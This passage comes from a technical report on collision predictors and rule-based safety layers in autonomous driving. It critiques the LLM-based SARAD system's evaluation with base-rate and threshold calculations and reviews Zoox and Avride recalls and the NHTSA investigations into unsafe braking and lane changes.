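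Even the full system crashed in 7.1% of the two-lane test episodes and 13.4% when the road had more lanes. The crash rate per cut-in must be higher, because a nearby car cut in with a probability of at most one in nine, and many episodes may have had no cut-in. Yan and colleagues do not explain why the two-lane system crashed in testing but never in training.

The speeds were also very low for a highway. The ego vehicle's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. With the simulation's maximum braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle can stop from 10 m/s in about 8 metres. From 30 m/s it would need 75 metres, which is more than the system's 50-metre range for detecting other cars.

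## SARAD: a language model as collision predictor

Surrey's rules corrected a policy's mistakes during training, while *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent many of them. It replaces the random actions of exploration with actions chosen by a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. A second, much smaller language model scores the collision risk of each proposed action, and handwritten rules take over when the score is too high. The tests use highway-env, an open-source simulator, with four lanes, nine other cars and five possible actions.

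### Advice in place of random exploration

The policy is a deep Q-network. With probability ε, when an ordinary deep Q-network would choose a random action, the program instead prompts a commercial language model, Qwen-Plus, to choose one. The prompt describes the cars' positions and speeds in words and includes similar past situations from a database. After a crash, the program gives the language model the action that led to it, requests a different one and stores the answer in the database. Wu and colleagues do not mention testing the new answer in the simulator, so a second bad choice could be stored as a good one.

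The policy also earns a bonus for driving like the language model. Another network estimates the probability D that an action came from the language model, and the bonus is

−0.2 × ln(1 − D)

This is 0.14 points when D is 50% and 0.92 when D is 99%. The ordinary reward is at most 0.4 points per step for speed, and a crash loses 1 point, so the reward for closely resembling the language model can nearly cancel the penalty for a crash. The policy may also learn the language model's biases. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models of up to 14 billion parameters to shape driving rewards, and found a consistent bias towards cautious driving despite explicit instructions to be efficient.

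### Whose actions the predictor checks

The collision predictor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads a description of the current moment and one proposed action, and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system switches to emergency braking, lane keeping or maintaining a minimum distance, depending on the level of risk. Wu and colleagues do not report the threshold, the risk levels or the minimum distance.

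According to the SARAD paper, the score determines whether to "override the LLM's decision", meaning the large language model's choice during exploration. The introduction describes the predictor more broadly, as a last layer of safety in case either the language model or the learned policy fails, but the paper never clearly states that the predictor checks the finished policy's actions. The paper also argues that the finished policy can run in real time because language-model calls occur mainly early in training. Checking every action would require a call at every step, so the finished policy probably drives without the predictor.

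By the end of training, ε has fallen to 5%, so if the predictor checks only the language model's choices, about 95% of the car's actions go unchecked.

### Labels from the last three frames

The researchers trained the predictor on 40,000 state-action pairs collected beforehand in the simulator. Half came from the three frames before a collision, and half from randomly chosen moments with no collision risk for three frames.

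It is unclear how long three frames last. By default, highway-env computes 15 frames a second, but the policy chooses an action only once a second, according to the simulator's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Highway*. Three frames could therefore last 0.2 seconds or, if each frame is a decision, 3 seconds. A warning 0.2 seconds before a crash leaves almost no time to brake.

Three seconds would cause a different problem. Suppose a car maintains its speed, accelerates, and then changes lanes into another car. All three actions would get the "collision" label, although only the lane change caused the crash. The predictor could then learn to raise alarms for harmless actions.

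The safe examples may also be too easy. If "no collision risk" excludes near misses, the predictor learns to tell crashes from quiet driving but not from near misses, where it would be most likely to give a false alarm.

The inputs include every car's sideways speed, so the predictor can in principle recognise a car drifting into the lane. However, the inputs describe a single moment, whereas the recurrent network in the Ford and Michigan system also used data from earlier moments.

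### What a balanced training set hides

Half of the training examples are dangerous, but almost every moment of ordinary driving is safe. The next table shows the effect of this difference using hypothetical figures. It assumes that one state in 1,000 is dangerous and that the predictor correctly classifies 95% of dangerous states and 95% of safe states.

| Out of 100,000 states | Dangerous | Safe |
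|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. On a balanced test set, 95% of the same predictor's alarms would be real. At one decision per second, the predictor would give about 180 false alarms an hour.

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general formula:

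share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of states that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous states that trigger an alarm, and f is the share of safe states that trigger one. In the example, f would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Measurements on a different collision monitor fit this formula closely. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will bring it within a metre of another road user. One version was trained on simulated emergencies, where 50.4% of the plans were dangerous, and another on recorded traffic, where 8.1% were. With the threshold set to catch half of the dangerous plans, 95% of the alarms were real in the simulator and 63% in recorded traffic. The simulator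 result implies a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With that rate and 8.1% of plans dangerous, the formula gives 62% real alarms. If only one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, under 2% of the alarms would be real.

Xiong and colleagues also counted false alarms per minute. When they allowed one every two minutes, the monitor missed 46% to 66% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planning system. They could not test a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour, because they had only 50 minutes of recorded driving.

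### Where to set the threshold

Balanced training data also inflate the score. The odds of danger are 1 to 1 in the training set but 1 to 999 in the illustrative traffic. Dividing the predictor's odds by 999 gives the real odds. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, a risk of about 0.9%.

| Score after balanced training | Real risk if one state in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|
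| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

This correction works only if the safe examples are typical of safe driving, so leaving out near misses would spoil it.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the distortion in classifiers built from decision trees. Discarding cases from the common class until the two classes were the same size raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.05 to 0.19. The classifiers still ranked cases almost as well as before, so a test of ranking would not have revealed the problem. For classifiers trained with artificial examples of the rare class, adjusting the scores afterwards on separate data cut the gap from 0.06 to 0.02. But *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, describes earlier research in which balanced training led to overestimated risks that standard adjustments could not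 fully correct.

With accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, show that an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed collision)

If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the probability of a collision is 1/11, or about 9%. That corresponds to a score of 99% in the table. A score threshold of 50% would be right only if a missed collision were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

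Such a ratio is reasonable if a false alarm means easing off the accelerator, and a predictor could then be useful even if 98% of its alarms are false. The same ratio is much harder to justify when an alarm triggers emergency braking on a highway, because needless braking can itself cause a crash, as the section on Zoox explains.

Other researchers do explain how they set their thresholds. *RESPOND* (2025), another driving system that uses a language model, prioritises collision avoidance once a risk measure reaches 0.75. Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. That criterion does not account for how rare danger is, so it suits their simulated emergencies better than ordinary driving.

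Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use only held-out dangerous examples to set the threshold, so that nearly all of them would trigger an alarm. As few as 20 examples can guarantee an average miss rate of about 5%, provided that new dangers resemble the examples. A poor predictor also meets the guarantee but gives more false alarms. SARAD's 20,000 collision pairs would have been more than enough for this method.

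### Comparing the versions

Wu and colleagues compared the full SARAD system with a plain deep Q-network and three simpler versions of SARAD. The simpler versions predict collisions with a conventional classifier that combines decision trees and logistic regression. The next table gives the late-training results, with each version adding to or changing the one above.

| | Average episode length | Average reward per step | Total reward per episode |
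|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 23.3 | 0.942 | 22.6 |
| SARAD with conventional predictor | 24.4 | 0.950 | 23.9 |
| Bonus for imitating the language model added | 24.4 | 0.948 | 23.8 |
| Database of past situations added | 24.4 | 0.949 | 23.8 |
| Language model as predictor (full system) | 24.9 | 0.948 | 24.2 |

The full system's episodes last 1.6 seconds longer than the plain network's. The simplest version of SARAD accounts for 1.1 seconds of this, and replacing the conventional predictor with a language model adds 0.5 seconds. The learning curves show a single training run for each version, and the researchers give no measure of variation between runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

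No version uses the language model's advice without a predictor, so the first 1.1 seconds could come entirely from better exploration.

Exploration also continues during these measurements. At a rate of 5%, about 70% of episodes with 24 decisions include at least one exploratory action. The plain network chooses such actions at random and may steer into another car, while SARAD follows the language model's advice. Some of SARAD's advantage may disappear once exploration stops, but the researchers report no separate test of the finished policies.

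Wu and colleagues also don't make clear how much of training "late training" covers. They report 160,000 episodes of training and give these results for the last 80,000 steps. At about 25 steps per episode, those steps are only the last 2% of training, but if 160,000 is actually the number of steps, they are the last half.

The average reward per step hardly changes, but it is a poor measure for detecting crashes. The reward formula in the paper allows at most 0.4 points per step before the imitation bonus, so averages near 0.94 must use a different scale. They may come from the simulator's own reward, which the Farama Foundation's published code rescales to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a crash lowers the reward for one step by 0.67 points, which lowers the average over 24 steps by less than 0.03. The total reward adds little because it mostly follows the episode length.

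Over all of training, the full system had the longest episodes but the lowest average reward per step, 0.913 compared with 0.920 for the plain network. It may have survived longer partly by driving more slowly.

### What the average length shows about collisions

An episode ends when the car crashes or after 40 seconds. If the lengths in the table are in seconds, an average of 24.9 means that many episodes ended in a crash. The share depends on when the crashes happened:

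share of episodes with a crash = (40 − average length) / (40 − average time of crash)

| Average time of crash | Full system | Plain deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 38% | 42% |
| 10 s | 50% | 56% |
| 20 s | 76% | 84% |

At least 38% of the full system's episodes ended in a crash, even if every crash happened immediately. That is at least one crash for every 66 seconds of simulated driving, although exploratory actions may have caused some of these crashes.

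Average episode length does not show which system crashed less often. If the full system's crashes came after 20 seconds on average and the plain network's after 5, their crash rates would be 76% and 48%, so the full system would crash much more often despite its longer episodes. Wu and colleagues do not report a collision rate, an accuracy figure for the predictor, or a test of its false alarms.

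Crashes are so frequent in this simulation that at least 4.5% of all states are dangerous, if the three seconds before each crash count as dangerous. Nearly half of the illustrative predictor's alarms would then be real, compared with 2% in the safer traffic. The same predictor would therefore look much better during training than it would with a policy that seldom gets into danger.

### A language-model predictor with measured errors

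*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) reports many of these missing figures for a predictor of similar size in the same simulator. Its 0.5-billion-parameter language model forecasts how nearby cars will move in the two seconds after each available action. Ordinary code then checks the forecast for collisions and for any time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. Jev, a separate commercial model, uses the results to choose an action, so the driver is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

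The researchers labeled the training data by simulating every available action for two seconds from each recorded moment. Each label therefore describes the result of one action, which avoids blaming a harmless action for a later mistake.

The SARAD paper compares the language model with a constant-velocity forecast, like the one in Honda's intersection system. The next table gives collision rates for highway merging in the simulator and for recorded US freeway traffic.

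| | Dangerous actions detected | False alarms among safe actions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no forecast | – | – | 26.0% |
| Simulator, constant velocity | 89.1% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Simulator, language model | 94.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Recorded traffic, no forecast | – | – | 48.2% |
| Recorded traffic, constant velocity | 92.3% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| Recorded traffic, language model | 92.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% |

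Nearly all of the safety benefit came from having a forecast at all. The constant-velocity version avoided collisions about as well as the language model. In SARAD, the conventional classifier likewise performed nearly as well as the language model.

The language model's main advantage was fewer false alarms. The constant-velocity forecast assumes that the car behind will not slow down, so it often treats braking as dangerous. When a passenger asked the car to stop during merging, the constant-velocity forecast flagged braking as a rear-end collision risk in 36% of decisions, compared with 9% for the language model. The car stopped in 90 of 100 cases with the constant-velocity forecast and in all 100 with the language model.

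Even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% would be too high for a system that brakes hard at every alarm. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. Qu and colleagues' system partly avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts for all the available actions, so after a false alarm about one action it can choose another safe one instead of making an emergency stop.

Better detection would not have prevented most of the remaining crashes. In eight of the language-model version's twelve merging collisions, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and the predictor had marked every available action as dangerous for several steps before the crash.

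## Two Zoox recalls: a missed collision and a false alarm

Zoox's recall filings are useful because they provide evidence about prediction and braking on public roads, while most results for the research systems in the earlier sections come from simulated traffic. The filings do not show that Zoox trained its driving policy by reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence about those research systems.

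Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with NHTSA in the spring of 2025. In one case, the software relied on a wrong forecast and a robotaxi hit another car. In the other, the software braked needlessly hard and motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox vehicles. Zoox owns and operates its whole fleet, so a recall means a formal defect notice and a software update. Both times, Zoox had installed the update before filing the notice.

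### A car that stopped instead of crossing

On the afternoon of 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi was driving east in the right lane of a Las Vegas street. The crash report that Zoox submitted, published by NHTSA (2025), gives this sequence:

1. A passenger car began what looked like a left turn across the eastbound lanes, in front of the robotaxi.
2. The robotaxi's software expected the car to keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right.
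3. The car stopped abruptly to give way and stayed in the shoulder lane.
4. The robotaxi braked hard, but its front hit the left front of the car.

A car turning left across the eastbound lanes comes from the right-hand side of the road, so steering right would have taken the robotaxi behind the car if the car had kept moving. Once the car stopped, steering right took the robotaxi towards it. The robotaxi might have missed the car by staying in its lane, but Zoox doesn't give the distances needed to check this.

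Both vehicles had only minor damage, and nobody reported an injury at the scene. The other driver later filed a claim for neck, back and wrist pain.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would move into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi based its planned path on that prediction and could not respond in time when it proved wrong. The software had detected the car and reacted to it, but wrongly treated the new path as safe.

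The word "confident" matters because a planner can allow for an uncertain forecast. Suppose that hitting a stopped car is ten times as bad as braking needlessly for one that drives on. Under Motro and colleagues' formula, the planner should then guard against a stop whenever its probability exceeds about 9%. If the true probability is 20% and the predictor puts it at 2%, the planner will steer to the right. The predictor is correct that the car will probably cross, but its overconfidence makes the plan dangerous. An uncertainty estimate like the MIT predictor's would help only if its networks gave different predictions for such a car.

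Zoox found that the problem occurs only above 40 mph (about 18 m/s) but did not explain why. Stopping distance is a likely reason. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 mph and 8 metres from 25 mph, so a slower robotaxi has more room to recover from a wrong forecast. The crash report lists a speed of only 11 mph, presumably because the robotaxi had already braked.

Zoox's descriptions of the other car also differ. In the recall filing, the company describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway and then halts, but its public statement, quoted by Quartz, describes a car "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. Both could be true at different moments. But a driver who creeps out of a driveway is often waiting for a gap, so a confident forecast that the car will cross is harder to excuse if it was creeping.

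### Nine days to a software update

Zoox responded quickly, as the chronology in the filing shows:

| Date in April 2025 | What Zoox did |
|---|---|
| 8 | Paused all driverless operations after the crash |
| 10 | Linked the problem to speeds above 40 mph and resumed driving in slower areas |
| 11 | Confirmed the cause and began testing new software in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers |
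| 13 | Reported the crash to NHTSA |
| 15 | Approved the update through its safety clearance process |
| 16–17 | Installed the update on all affected vehicles and resumed operations everywhere |

Restricting the robotaxis to slower roads was itself a safety rule. It required only knowing the conditions in which the existing predictor was dangerous, not improving the predictor.

The filing describes the permanent remedy only as a software update that addresses the problem. Zoox may have retrained the predictor on cars that creep forward and stop, made it less confident, or made the planner keep more distance regardless of the forecast. Retraining might fix the error at driveways but leave a similar one elsewhere. A more cautious planner would brake more often for cars that pose no danger, and too much braking was the subject of Zoox's other recall.

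### Two motorcycles and a needless stop

Recall 25E-019 covers 258 vehicles with software released before 5 November 2024. Zoox identified two situations, according to Claims Journal (2025). In the first, the traffic light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the second, a motorcyclist or cyclist approaches quickly from behind. Zoox's chronology includes one crash in each situation, both involving Toyota Highlanders fitted with the company's driving system and carrying a safety driver.

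The first happened in the Las Vegas area on 24 April 2024. The Zoox vehicle was turning right at low speed when it braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist behind had accelerated, apparently to overtake, and hit the left rear of the vehicle. The crash report from NHTSA (2024) lists the vehicle's speed as 2 mph. The motorcyclist fell but reported no injury. The Zoox safety driver later reported lower back pain.

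Four days later, in San Francisco, a Zoox vehicle set off from a traffic light and began bearing right through the intersection. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind it and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the right rear of the vehicle. The NHTSA (2024) report lists a speed of 7 mph. The rider appeared to have scraped hands and declined medical attention.

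The San Francisco crash is the clearer false alarm, because Zoox acknowledges that the collision forecast was wrong. Zoox describes the software in the Las Vegas crash as overcautious, which could mean that the forecast was reasonable but the braking was too strong.

Braking was also an especially bad response in San Francisco because the supposed danger came from behind. Suppose the Zoox vehicle is travelling at 7 mph (3.1 m/s) and a rider 4 metres behind it is travelling at 6 m/s. If neither changes speed or direction, the rider reaches the vehicle in 1.4 seconds. If the vehicle brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the rider has only 0.8 seconds to steer around it.

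### What NHTSA concluded

NHTSA opened investigation PE24015 on 10 May 2024. In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), the agency pointed out that in both crashes the Zoox vehicle had braked for a road user whose front edge was not ahead of its own. It considered the risk "particularly acute" for people behind the vehicle, who could not reasonably anticipate the braking. It asked Zoox for the predicted paths of the other road users, the confidence of those predictions, and a monthly count of braking events above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). Ford's "brake hard" action, at 4 m/s², would just exceed that threshold.

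NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025 and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, two more than the chronology describes. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused an injury. NHTSA accepted Zoox's data as showing that the software update had resolved the problem, but reserved the right to act again.

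Zoox had argued that neither issue was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was slight. It also told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. However, Zoox had put temporary containment measures in place within a day of each crash, and kept them until it updated the test vehicles in July and the robotaxis in November. Those measures may explain the lack of new incidents in those months, which makes the record weaker evidence for the update.

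The four collisions also do not show how often the software braked unnecessarily. A false alarm causes a rear-end crash only if somebody is close behind and fails to react, so there may have been many more false alarms than crashes. As the SARAD example showed, even an accurate predictor can produce mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. NHTSA's closing summary does not give the number of hard-braking events or the miles driven, so readers cannot estimate a rate from it.

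### A follower one second behind

The two motorcycle crashes happened at very low speeds, but the same false alarm is more dangerous in faster traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another car follows one second behind at the same speed, so the gap is 15 metres. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the result for four kinds of false alarm.

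| The ego vehicle brakes at | For how long | Smallest gap behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | one second | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | one second | 3 m |
| 4 m/s² | until it stops | 6 m |
| 8 m/s² | until it stops | crash at 11 m/s |

In the last case, the ego vehicle stops after 14 metres, so the follower has 15 + 14 = 29 metres to stop. It travels 22.5 metres before its driver reacts and needs another 14 to brake, a total of 36.5 metres. It therefore hits the ego vehicle at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h).

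Because both cars brake equally hard, only the follower's reaction time matters, as in the RSS example. A one-second headway therefore leaves no margin even for a driver who reacts in one second, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake has less time.

Based on the first row, a compromise would be to brake moderately for a second while the system checks whether the danger is real. If it is, the car would be 2 metres farther along and 4 m/s faster after that second than if it had braked at 8 m/s² from the start. A safety layer could choose between moderate and hard braking by measuring the gap to the vehicle behind, which Ford's check never does in the ego vehicle's own lane.

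Braking can also cause a crash when no prediction is involved. In February 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco braked during a right turn because of a system fault, and the car behind hit it, according to another report from NHTSA (2024). The braking was a fallback to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". In June 2025, an SUV hit a Zoox robotaxi that had slowed almost to a stop at traffic cones, according to NHTSA (2025). The cones were real, so this was not necessarily a false alarm, but slowing carried the same risk of being hit from behind.

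### Avride's lane changes

Software from a second company, Avride, made dangerous sideways movements. Avride has offered rides to the public in Dallas through Uber since December 2025, with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026. Its opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Investigators watched videos of Avride cars moving into vehicles in the next lane, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects, and wrote that the driving might show "inappropriate assertiveness".

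One of the crashes happened in slow traffic in Dallas in February 2026. An Avride car began moving into a lane where a pickup truck was passing it, according to NHTSA's crash report (2026).

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles that August. Avride acknowledges in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its cars could veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe distance from it. It writes that the system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's, but Avride does not say whether the system misjudged where the other vehicle would go or chose a bad manoeuvre despite a correct forecast. Like Zoox, Avride does not describe how it trained the policy.

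Avride's remedy is more informative than Zoox's. Updates released between January and March 2026 limited sideways manoeuvres, restricted which lanes the car could enter, and blocked lane changes when the system identified a possible conflict. The updates work much like the masks and lane-change checks in the research systems, and like them cannot block a lane change for a conflict the software fails to identify. Avride finished installing the updates on 27 April. The crashes that prompted the investigation date from December to April, so some happened during the rollout, and Avride does not report how many happened with each software version.

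The operator was meant to be the last safeguard, but the sideways movements came with too little warning for a person to take over reliably. Avride therefore began installing another update that alerts the operator to a possible collision. An alert must come early enough for the operator to react and correct the car's path. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s moves 1.5 metres before the operator touches the wheel.

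### Rule checks in commercial systems

Companies now describe their own versions of the safety layers in this report. Zoox (2026) writes that an extra collision-checking layer, with its own perception and algorithms, tests the main system's planned path and can intervene. A Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes the perception part of its Collision Avoidance System as a mixture of "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning", similar to the pairing of rule and predictor in the Ford and Michigan system. According to Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company's Halos safety system for self-driving cars similarly pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. An earlier Nvidia system, Safety Force Field, could veto and correct the main planner's decision. Nvidia's Julia Ng described it as provably safe, provided that all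 road users follow its rules and the car's sensors and controls work within their design limits.

A separate check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the main system, and separate perception should make that more likely. The companies' descriptions omit how often their checks intervene, how many of those interventions are false alarms, and how many collisions the checks miss. Zoox's patent application *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) had already outlined a second system for validating planned paths, but the company's filing on the Las Vegas crash does not mention such a system. The hard braking just before impact could have come from a separate check that reacted too late, or from the main planner after its forecast failed.

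Zoox's main safety measure is its estimate of miles driven per collision, injury or death, which it compares with figures for human drivers. To find dangerous situations, it uses a search similar in purpose to adaptive stress testing, then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters each one. A rare danger therefore has little effect on the estimate, even if the car handles it badly. Zoox acknowledges this weakness and keeps a separate set of rare emergencies in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

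Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework reflects the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox publishes neither its fleet's current figure under the framework nor how much safer than a human driver it aims to be. Three weeks before publishing the framework, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene. A collision checker may not be designed to recognise smoke, so that incident is only weak evidence against the checker.
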